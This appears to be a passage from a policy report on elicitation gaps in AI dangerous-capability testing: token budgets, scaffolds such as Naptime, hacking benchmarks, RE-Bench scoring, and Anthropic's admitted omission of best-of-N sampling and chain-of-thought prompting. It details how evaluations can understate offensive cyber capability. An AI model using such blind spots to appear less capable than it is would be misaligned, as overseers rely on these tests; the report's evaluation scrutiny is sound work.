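tokens. With 1,000 new tokens per step, a hundred steps use about 5 million, although the finished text is only 100,000 tokens long. A budget that sounds enormous may therefore stop a run after a couple of hours' worth of human work.

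In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical of cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

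AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, an average gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would be below the invented developer's 20% threshold at 2 million tokens but exceed it above about 14 million. The longer test isn't very expensive. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, though the total adds up over many tasks and repeats.

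Irregular suggests choosing a token budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a good guide to what the hypothetical gang would spend, since it can rob any company and wants to do so cheaply. A spy who needs one particular company's secrets would pay for tokens well beyond that point.

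A fixed token budget affects the longest tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model needed to solve it. When the human time doubled, the tokens needed rose by roughly 60% to 100%. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

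The token budget has a large effect on time horizons. On AISI's shorter hacking exercises, the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend in time horizons over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer that kept its old token limit would have underestimated both its latest model and the pace of progress.

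#### Where extra tokens help

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, and compared their scores at the largest budget that is typical of published tests with their scores at a much larger one:

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
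| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because some published tests already allow so many tokens. When AISI instead raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on software tasks rose by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

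On HealthBench, by contrast, models stopped improving even before they had used up the small typical budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little without useful feedback. Advice about a laboratory procedure is probably closer to the second case, at least when nobody can test it. But a flat curve shows only that longer runs don't help with that setup. Allowing several submissions raised the share of HealthBench answers that met a set standard by 14.2 percentage points.

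Cybersecurity is the clearest case of scores that keep rising with larger token budgets. On 71 of AISI's hacking exercises, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get any further, while Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. In April, AISI had expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, but this later result came from a newer version of the model.

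A larger compute budget can't improve a perfect score. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards disabled, the two models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so a larger budget could still raise its score.

### Computing beyond the amounts used in training

When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's score on a mathematics competition rose as it used more computing on each problem. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces the chart. Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (November 2026) argues that this kind of improvement can have two different limits.

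Suppose a developer trains a model to reason with at most 100,000 tokens per task. The model might improve as users raise its limit to 100,000 tokens but gain nothing from a higher limit. Tillman thinks there is fairly good evidence that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 behaved like this. Or the model might keep improving at a million tokens or more, although it never worked for that long in training, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He believes developers began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Compute extrapolation can also apply to the number of copies of a model that work together.

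A single unusually long training task would make the maximum a misleading reference point, since the model can't have learned much from one task. Tillman therefore uses an amount $N$ chosen so that 99% of all training compute goes to tasks that use no more than $N$ each. He then asks how many times $N$ a user can spend before performance stops rising, and how much weaker the gains are beyond $N$ than the earlier trend would predict. If $f$ is the curve fitted to results up to $N$, performance at a larger amount $x$ is

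$$f(N) + p\,[f(x) - f(N)],$$

where $p = 1$ means that the trend continues unchanged and $p = 0$ means that extra computing adds nothing. Suppose a model reaches 40% at $N$ and the trend predicts 50% at ten times $N$. If it actually scores 46%, then $p$ is 0.6.

If a model stops improving at $N$, its developer can test it there, because longer runs won't help, although repeated attempts still might. If it doesn't stop, the developer can't state a ceiling without also stating a budget, and has to test at the largest budget the attacker could use or estimate the result from shorter runs. Estimates are risky because $p$ may be well below 1 or may change as the budget grows. Outside testers usually don't know how much compute the developer used per task in training, so they can't tell where $N$ is.

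The hypothetical gang can spend about $300 on an attempt, which would buy roughly 250 million tokens at AISI's highest cost of $60 for up to 50 million. With the model that scores 30% at 50 million tokens, the gang's success rate would stay at 30% if the model gains nothing from longer runs, but would reach about 42% if it continues to gain 5.4 points each time the token count doubles. A test that ends at 50 million tokens can't distinguish between these two cases. In the second case, the gang's success rate would also rise by another 5.4 points each time the price of tokens halves, even with the same model and budget.

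## How large the gap has been in published tests

Published elicitation gaps range from almost nothing to 95 percentage points. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on a set of Meta's hacking tests and 100% when Google researchers ran the same tests with better methods. METR worked hard to improve an agent that already had basic tools and gained 8 points, which could have been chance. The size of the gap depends heavily on how much the first testers left out. Some gaps also come partly from a change in the model, the tasks or the scoring.

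### Meta's exploit tests and Project Naptime

Meta's CyberSecEval 2 is a collection of security tests for language models. In one category, the model has to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Meta gave each model the program's full source code and asked for an input that would exploit it. The model had to reply with the input alone, without any reasoning, and couldn't run the program. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1. Meta concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

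Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, considered this format unrealistically difficult, because people find such flaws by forming a guess, testing it and correcting it. Their scaffold, Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and software checked whether the exploit worked. They also reran Meta's original prompt with up to 20 attempts, which separates the effect of repetition from the effect of the scaffold:

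| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, most of the gain came from the scaffold. Repetition alone raised its score to 0.20, all of it from partial solutions, which earned half credit for an input of roughly the right length. Glazunov and Brand expected further attempts with Meta's prompt to level off at around 0.5. They didn't test reasoning and tools separately, so it's unclear from these results which mattered more.

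The weaker models gained much less. Glazunov and Brand thought smaller models struggled to make several tool calls in a row without a mistake. Another cause was the prompt, which, like Meta's, didn't tell the model that it had to exploit a flaw. Adding one sentence saying so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with 20 attempts. The rerun was meant to correct poor elicitation, but without that sentence it missed more than half of what this model could do.

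In another category, the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory. GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts, but much of this gain did not come from the model's prompts or tools. Glazunov and Brand had added software that detects memory errors more consistently, and this alone doubled the single-attempt score to 0.32. They also found that many of the programs could be crashed in an easy, unintended way. With that shortcut removed and the error detection in place, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 in one attempt with Meta's prompt and 0.32 with Naptime. With 20 attempts, these scores rose to 0.32 and 0.55. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime in a single attempt (0.22 instead of 0.27), but much better with 20 (0.58 instead of 0.32).

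A perfect score on the buffer overflow tests did not mean that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Every test program contained a flaw, and the model always knew how its input would reach the program, whereas much of the work in a large real system is finding the right place to look. Glazunov and Brand believed that such tools needed substantial progress before they would much affect security researchers' daily work. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, cited the Meta case as an example of bad elicitation but agreed that the model had no dangerous cyber capabilities. He objected to Meta's reasoning because tests run this way could not have ruled such capabilities out. In an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he had noted that Meta mentioned the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation in its next version, CyberSecEval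 3, but kept the same method.

The objection became more pressing as models improved. In October 2024, four months after the Naptime results, Google Project Zero (2024) used Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, to find an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. By 2026, Anthropic was limiting the initial release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could secure important systems before similar models became widely available. Meta's method had given reassuring scores to models that were harmless, and it might well have given a dangerous model the same scores.

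### The InterCode hacking tasks

InterCode-CTF consists of 100 exercises from a hacking practice site for high-school students. In each, the model has to find a hidden string. The benchmark's creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40%. Google DeepMind reported 29% for Gemini 1.0, and a team using a specialised scaffold called EnIGMA reached 72%. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from Palisade Research, then reported 95% with fairly simple methods.

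These four scores don't measure an elicitation gap, because the teams used different models and different sets of tasks. Palisade left out 15 exercises, mostly because they needed web pages that were no longer available, and solved 81 of the remaining 85. If all 15 counted as failures, its score would be 81%, which is much closer to EnIGMA's but still higher.

Palisade's own experiments allow a better comparison, with one model, GPT-4o, on the same 85 exercises:

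| Set-up | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| Simple scaffold, one attempt | 26 (31%) |
| Simple scaffold, ten attempts | 43 (51%) |
| Improved scaffold, up to five attempts | 79 (93%) |

The simple scaffold let the model issue ten commands per attempt and showed it only its last five commands and the first 500 characters of each output. The improved version allowed 30 turns, kept the full history and showed up to 3,500 characters of each output. It also had common hacking tools installed and made the model write down a thought before each command and a plan partway through. Letting a stronger model, o1-preview, write the plan brought the total to 81.

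To see which changes mattered, Turtayev and colleagues removed some of them one at a time from this best version. The model solved eight fewer exercises when they turned off a feature that makes it write its commands in a valid format, which was the largest drop. It solved four fewer when they went back to ten turns. Removing the extra tools, removing the plan, or cutting the time limit for each command from five minutes to ten seconds each led to a drop of three, which is small enough to be chance. They considered the written thoughts their most important improvement but didn't measure the effect of removing them.

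Turtayev and colleagues also tried Tree of Thoughts, which tests five possible commands at each step and continues from the two most promising. It did no better than the simpler scaffold and worse than repeated attempts.

GPT models may have seen some of the answers in training. Agents occasionally submitted the hidden string from a different exercise. Turtayev and colleagues checked by asking the agent to submit answers without solving anything. It got nine right, but the result was inconclusive because it got most of them so quickly that the exercises may have been easy. Memorised answers could have raised the score in every row of the table, though not necessarily by the same amount.

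### RE-Bench and the choice of scoring method

RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks from METR, such as speeding up a training script without changing the result. Each takes an expert several hours. A model scores 0 if it only matches the weak solution it starts with, and 1 if it matches an expert's solution. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported an average of 0.24 on four of the tasks.

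Stein-Perlman noticed that the previous model, commonly called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, had scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests but 0.51 in METR's, on the same four tasks. This gap of 0.30 between the testers' scores was ten times the gap between the two models' scores. If METR's score was higher because of better elicitation, Anthropic's scores were weak evidence of what either model could do.

But nobody has shown how much of the difference elicitation explains. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's because their infrastructure differed. Stein-Perlman assumed that weaker elicitation explained the difference, but acknowledged in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that METR's way of reporting results seemed complicated and that he hadn't investigated it. He also noted that Anthropic had run one of the tasks only four times, even though results varied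 widely between runs.

The scoring method can greatly change a RE-Bench result. Google originally reported about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Stein-Perlman. In May 2025, it recalculated the result using METR's methodology and got 0.73, as reported in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). Stein-Perlman explains that the new figure gives the model credit for several attempts instead of one.

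Suppose a model scores 1, matching the expert, in 15% of its runs and 0 in the rest. Its average score is 0.15. If a tester instead counts only the best of every eight runs, the average rises to $1 - 0.85^8 \approx 0.73$, even though the model's work hasn't changed. Real runs produce many scores between 0 and 1, but taking the best of several still raises the average. A similar difference in scoring could account for part or all of the gap between Anthropic and METR.

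Google still described the model's average performance as roughly 10–30% of a human expert's, and still argued from its poor median performance that it probably couldn't speed up AI research significantly. This argument for inability is based on a typical run, but someone who can run the model many times and pick the best output would do much better than the median.

### One attempt or several

Stein-Perlman criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks, since real users can often try several times and keep the best result. This criticism is most convincing where results are easy to compare, such as when a user can time two versions of a program and keep the faster one.

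In one run reported by Anthropic, a model made a training program more than seven times as fast, while the reference solution managed about four times. The model then broke its own work and ended with a program slower than the original. Anthropic's chart counted the best speed reached in each run, but a tester who looked only at the final program would have recorded a failure.

In Anthropic's main software test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved an average of 23% of 42 difficult tasks in single attempts, against a threshold of 50%. Anthropic had earlier planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model that passes 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. The published average isn't enough to tell whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have crossed the threshold under that rule. Ten attempts would leave the score at 23% if the model always solved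 the same tasks and never any others, but would raise it to 93% if the model had a 23% chance on every task.

One argument for single attempts is that Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could reliably do most tasks that take a junior engineer two to eight hours, and a model that succeeds one time in ten isn't reliable. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him about this test and that he couldn't yet state that person's case properly. His criticism is stronger for tasks with a measurable result, such as program speed, than for open-ended research, where picking the best of ten attempts may take an expert. Anthropic used several attempts in other parts of the same evaluation, such as its cyber tests.

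### Where extra elicitation added little

A March 2024 study by METR measured how much post-training enhancements improve a model's performance as an agent. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, fixing servers, answering research questions and a little hacking. Each run had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had stopped rising.

METR first put three versions of GPT-4 into the same simple scaffold, which could run command-line and Python code. The base model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, solved 5% of the tasks, while the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. METR saw a gain of about the same size when it replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

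METR then kept the June model and improved the scaffold. It adopted OpenAI's format for calling tools, revised the prompts, and added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing the web and viewing images. In the most advanced version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose one. With these changes, the score rose from 30% to 38%. Each figure had a margin of error of about 6 points, so the difference wasn't statistically significant. If the two errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

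METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. This is consistent with the Naptime results, because METR's starting point already had the reasoning, command line and feedback that Meta's test lacked, so the 30% included most of the easy gains.

In the same study, METR also ran the model in two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and it did noticeably worse in both than in METR's own simple scaffold. A tester who downloads a popular scaffold and assumes it elicits the model well could therefore get a lower score than one who writes a few basic functions.

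The 25-point gain from OpenAI's training may be an overestimate. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and it chose some tasks partly because a similar agent had sometimes succeeded at them. The 8-point gain may be too low. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service and didn't try some obvious methods, such as training on human demonstrations. OpenAI may have done less to develop dangerous skills, so easy gains might remain there, but few of the tasks tested those skills. The models also date from 2023 and, unlike later models, couldn't benefit from long runs.

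Some of the biology tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet also showed little benefit from more elicitation. Anthropic had experts grade the model's answers to 33 questions about biological weapons, and they found that extended reasoning often didn't seem to improve the answers. Longer reasoning raised the score on only one of four sets of multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, the set that asked the model to find errors in experimental procedures. These results match the earlier finding that written reasoning helps little when a question mostly tests knowledge. They don't show how much search or specialised software would have added, and Anthropic provided neither for the multiple-choice questions.

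### The audit of academic papers

Academic papers also influence beliefs about what AI can do. The September revision of *Frontier Lag*, first published in May 2026, covers papers from January 2022 to April 2026 in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. A keyword search found 112,303 papers. From their titles and abstracts, a language model identified 18,574 that had tested at least one named model on a practical task.

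The audit compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between tested and available models was growing by about 4 points a year.

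This number measures the choice of model, so it isn't an elicitation gap in the sense used so far. It is also uncertain, because only 18.4% of the papers with available full text gave a date for their tests and the audit had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Authors who report dates may be more careful to test recent models, so the true figure for all papers could lie between the two.

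The findings about disclosure are more relevant to elicitation. Of 524 full-text papers that tested models with a reasoning mode, only 111 (21%) stated whether it was on. Among abstracts, the share was 2.2%. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A policymaker who reads in an abstract that AI fails at some legal or medical task usually can't tell whether the model was allowed to reason.

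*Frontier Lag* didn't rerun any tests, so it can't show how many of these conclusions would change. In its illustrative calculation, nine shortcomings, including an older model, no reasoning and no tools, together reduce performance to about 12% of the best available. The calculation multiplies the losses as if they were independent, but one method can make up for the lack of another, so the true combined loss could be quite different. Several of the underlying comparisons also involve a change of model.

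### How typical the large gaps are

The reruns aren't a representative sample. Glazunov and Brand and the Palisade team both chose tests with low published scores and set out to raise them. Stein-Perlman described his own examples as cherry-picked. A researcher who reruns a test and gets the same score has little to publish, and a developer that elicits well the first time leaves no gap to find. The typical gap is therefore probably smaller than in the Meta and InterCode cases. METR's 8-point result is useful partly because METR published it even though it wasn't significant.

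Outsiders can find gaps by rerunning public tests on public models, but they can't rerun a developer's confidential biology tests, and they often can't see how the developer elicited its results. Reruns can also understate what a model can do, as when one added sentence nearly tripled Gemini 1.5 Flash's score. There is too little evidence to estimate the typical gap in developers' own tests.

Testers can hardly repeat Meta's exact error with a flagship model that always reasons before answering, but they can still set the token limit too low. In AISI's cyber tests, models needed a higher limit to solve roughly 8% of the tasks. That gain is far smaller than Naptime's, though AISI started from a much better set-up.

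The size of a gap also doesn't determine whether it matters for safety. GPT-4o's improvement from 31% to 93% on high-school hacking exercises didn't show that it could carry out a serious attack. Google's recalculation raised Gemini's RE-Bench score by almost 0.6 but didn't move the model past any of the company's thresholds.

A small gap can change a test's result when the model scores near the threshold. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write a program to remove near-duplicate entries from a file. It succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts (13%), and two more successes would have brought it to Anthropic's threshold of 20%. That gain is smaller than the 8 points METR couldn't distinguish from chance. Anthropic based its overall judgement on several tests, so this one wouldn't have decided the matter alone, but it would no longer have been evidence that the model was below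 the threshold.

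## Why basic methods have been left out

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had left basic elicitation methods out of some of its dangerous-capability evaluations. By contrast, outsiders found the gaps in Meta's tests and the InterCode exercises by rerunning them. Anthropic has said that short deadlines hurt the quality of its elicitation. The evidence for other causes of such omissions is mostly indirect.

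### The October 2024 admission

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy had been in force for almost 13 months when the company replaced it. Alongside the new version, it published a review of how well it had followed the old one. On its policy page, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after a three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomous abilities without updating the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an update.
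- Some of its tests "lacked some basic elicitation techniques", and it gave best-of-N sampling and chain-of-thought prompting as examples.
- In one domain, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic added that it had disclosed in an internal Capability Report that the techniques were missing, and that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. It said it was now systematically tracking such gaps to avoid repeating them.

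Anthropic gave a milder account the same day in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), writing that in some evaluations it "may have been able to elicit slightly better model performance" with standard techniques. On the policy page, Anthropic allowed for a large effect but called it unlikely. Someone who read only the announcement would have had no reason to think a large effect was possible. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can expect a slight improvement while accepting a small chance of a large one, but Anthropic published no scores to support either.

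The company also didn't say which evaluations or models the omission affected, how much the missing techniques would have changed the scores, or whether it had rerun any tests with them. The policy page refers readers to overviews of earlier assessments of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but doesn't connect the omission to either model. Because the Capability Report was internal, outsiders couldn't check the company's claim that the risk was low.

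Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) described an internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, that looked for weaknesses in the company's evaluations and safeguards. The team had written about potential under-elicitation alongside the evaluation report for Claude 3 Opus. The board received its comments, and Anthropic summarised them in a report to the US Department of Commerce. Anthropic hasn't said whether the comments concerned the same gaps it admitted in October. If they did, the company had known about those gaps for at least five months, so they weren't simply overlooked.

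### Whether "slightly" was a safe estimate

Anthropic's main reassurance was that its evaluation methodology still showed its models to be sufficiently far from the thresholds. But some of the tests behind that judgement omitted basic elicitation techniques, and a test that understates a model's ability also overstates the model's distance from the threshold.

Testing a model only once on each task can make it look further from a threshold than it is. Under the 2023 policy's rule for autonomous abilities, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Suppose a model has a 7% chance of completing each task on any one attempt. A tester who runs each task once will record an average score of 7%, which looks far from 50%. With ten attempts per task, the model should pass about 52% of the tasks ($1 - 0.93^{10}$),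 which is over the threshold.

This example assumes that the model has the same chance of success on every task, which makes repetition look especially useful. There is also no evidence that Anthropic made this particular mistake, because it didn't say whether the tests without best-of-N sampling included the autonomy tests. But the example does show that a low score from single attempts can't establish that repetition would have little effect.

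The claim that scores changed only "slightly" is easier to believe for chain-of-thought prompting. Many models already wrote out some reasoning unprompted, and written reasoning had added little on questions that mainly test knowledge. Scores on a biology quiz with single-letter answers might have changed by a point or two. Scores on a task with many dependent steps could have changed much more, particularly if the test had prevented the model from reasoning. Nobody outside the company can say which case is closer without knowing which evaluations were affected.

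### How the elicitation rule changed

Anthropic has had three main versions of its policy, and each says less than the last about how testers should elicit a model's abilities.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required effort | Best known techniques, costing up to 1% of training | Enough to extrapolate to realistic attackers | No separate requirement |
| Methods named | Fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools, prompt engineering | Scaffolds, fine-tuning, expert prompting | None |
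| Margin below the threshold | Sixfold in effective compute | Informal forecasts | No fixed figure |
| Timing | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Every fourfold increase, or six months of new methods | A Risk Report every three to six months |

#### The 2023 rule

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required stronger safeguards for any model that could do certain dangerous things, either immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. If a model cost $100 million to train, testers would have to consider what someone could do with less than $1 million of further work. Anthropic wanted to measure a model's underlying ability partly because a thief could almost certainly remove its refusals for less than that 1%.

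Testers had to use the best elicitation techniques the company knew of. For the autonomy tests, they also had to train the model in general computer use, allow about $1,000 of computing per attempt, and have a person read the transcripts to find out why the model failed. The $1,000 was meant to match the cost of an expert's eight-hour day, and testers were to raise it to account for known improvements they hadn't yet implemented.

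Chain-of-thought prompting was well known by then and counts as prompt engineering. The policy's rule of one success in ten tries gave models credit for repeated attempts, although it didn't mention best-of-N sampling by name. So the policy already covered the methods in the October admission, at least in general terms.

The sixfold buffer was meant to stop Anthropic from training a dangerous model between tests. The company set its tests to trigger when a model's effective compute was still six times below the level that worried it. In the worst case, a model would narrowly miss the trigger and then gain four times the effective compute before the next test, which would still leave it a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) below that level.

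Missing elicitation could easily use up that remaining margin. In this worst case, if a better method improves a model as much as doubling its effective compute would, someone using the method could already reach the dangerous level. Davidson and colleagues' ninefold estimate for chain-of-thought prompting is larger than the entire buffer. That estimate comes from school mathematics, which most of Anthropic's tests did not resemble, but a buffer measured with poor elicitation doesn't reliably cover the capabilities that poor elicitation misses.

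Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions, and thought this posed minimal risk while model abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. It didn't say whether this was one of the domains where elicitation techniques were missing. If it was, the two shortfalls would have made each other worse.

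#### The 2024 rule

In the October 2024 version, Anthropic replaced the 1% figure with the comparison to realistic attackers described earlier, and made basic fine-tuning the minimum. The new rule didn't name best-of-N sampling or chain-of-thought prompting, although the company had just admitted leaving both out. The new rule's phrase "expert prompting" presumably includes chain-of-thought prompting, but no comparable phrase covers repeated attempts, which a realistic attacker would make.

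Anthropic said that specific methods can go out of date as research advances, and that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict exactly how large the buffer needed to be. These are reasonable arguments against fixed numbers. A rule requiring a chain-of-thought prompt would have needed revising within a year or two, because reasoning models don't need one. And 1% of training cost can be far too much for one threat and too little for another.

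These arguments are weaker against a list of basic methods, which Anthropic could have updated at any time. In May 2024, the company hoped that future versions of the policy would include "more precise and principled claims" about what sufficient elicitation looks like. It also explained that this was difficult because there is no clear line between trying extremely hard to elicit an ability and training the model to have it. The October rule is arguably more principled, because it refers to a real attacker, but it isn't more precise.

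On an online forum, a critic called Anthropic's 2024 policy almost maximally flexible. The critic asked why the company needed more flexibility after a year in which it had presumably learned more about the risks, and objected that the final judgement belonged to a chief executive with strong incentives to release models. Another commenter replied that the 2023 policy hadn't fully specified its evaluations either. The critic withdrew that part of the complaint but still thought the old triggers were more objective, because they depended on test results such as passing half of the tasks.

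The critic has a point about objectivity, but testers left out basic techniques even while the more specific policy required the best known ones. The requirement was useful afterwards, because Anthropic could compare its practice with it and had a reason to report the difference.

#### The 2026 rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no separate elicitation requirement. The company promises to put significant effort into investigating the case that its models are risky, and to describe its evaluations and their results in its Risk Reports. But it doesn't commit to any standard of prompting, sampling or fine-tuning.

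This followed a complete rewrite in February. Anthropic (2026) said then that preset capability levels had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

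Dropping the elicitation rule matters less for biology if a model already passes the quick tests, because better elicitation then adds little information and the company has to argue about safeguards and real-world difficulty instead. It matters more where the company still relies on a model's limits, as it did in 2026 for harm a model might do on its own initiative. Neither the February announcement nor the policy's changelog gives a specific reason for dropping the rule.

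In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that they first reacted negatively to the rewritten policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its implied commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. They became more positive after studying it, partly because no other leading developer explained its release decisions as systematically. But they note that the new system still relied largely on self-reporting and required an independent review only under narrow conditions.

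Later versions widened those conditions a little. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, has been able to request an external review since April 2026. The company also plans to commission a yearly check on whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That check might well miss an omission like the one in 2024, because leaving out best-of-N sampling would no longer break a specific rule. An expert reviewing the Risk Report could still notice the omission if the report described the tests in enough detail.

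### Deadlines and cost

Deadlines are the best-documented cause. Anthropic's teams refined their elicitation during a three-day delay in 2024, which the company believed produced better evaluations. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". According to the changelog, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods.

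Anthropic did not say outright that deadlines led to the missing techniques, so that link is an inference. The inference is more convincing for best-of-N sampling than for chain-of-thought prompting, which takes only a sentence asking the model to reason before it answers. Running every task ten times takes longer, and someone may have to read or grade all the results. Still, a team with very little time might also leave out chain-of-thought prompting, either because it reused an old test without checking the prompt or because the change would require new scoring software.

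Anthropic had chosen a three-month interval so that it would notice improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Testing every six months instead can make each result better when it is new, but leaves it longer to go out of date. The company faced a similar problem with its Risk Reports. Since July 2026, a report has been allowed to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to rush their analysis of very recent changes.

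There is also good evidence that testing takes a lot of time and labor, but nobody has documented that this caused the 2024 omission. In May of that year, Anthropic described trials with human participants as time-intensive and realistic virtual environments as among the most engineering-intensive kinds of evaluation. When a task involved the open internet, staff had to review the model's use of tools by hand. Quizzes were comparatively easy to design and run, but their format made them less realistic.

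Staff time is a better explanation than computing costs, which alone probably weren't the problem. Ten attempts produce ten times as many transcripts, and for open-ended biology questions, an expert might have to read every answer to find the best one. The 2023 policy listed five sample autonomy tasks. At the maximum of $1,000 per attempt, ten attempts at each would cost $50,000, compared with $5,000 for one attempt at each, which is little money for a company that trains leading models.

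Cost also can't explain why testers would leave out chain-of-thought prompting, because the few hundred extra tokens the model writes per question cost almost nothing.

### Separate teams and default settings

When several teams build tests, some can leave out techniques if nobody checks that they all use the same methods. This explanation for the 2024 case is an inference, though it fits the circumstances. In May 2024, four teams at Anthropic were working on evaluations: Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science, Finetuning and Alignment Stress Testing. Their work covered cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and used quizzes, automated tasks, human trials and expert testing. The company said this work required a high level of central coordination.

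It also said in October that it was "now systematically tracking" elicitation gaps, which suggests it hadn't done so before. At the time, it was recruiting a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the many teams involved. The teams may still have had a shared checklist, and a specialist in biology may have known about best-of-N sampling and decided it didn't suit a particular test.

The Alignment Stress Testing team's comments on Claude 3 Opus complicate this explanation. If the team had found the same gaps, then someone at the company was looking across the different tests. Poor communication alone wouldn't explain why the gaps remained, because someone would also have had to decide that fixing them wasn't urgent.

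Default settings are another possible cause. A chatbot normally gives a customer one answer to a question, and in early 2024 a model might not reason at length unless asked. A tester who sends questions the same way will leave out repeated attempts, and possibly written reasoning, without deciding to. Meta's original hacking test was even more restrictive.

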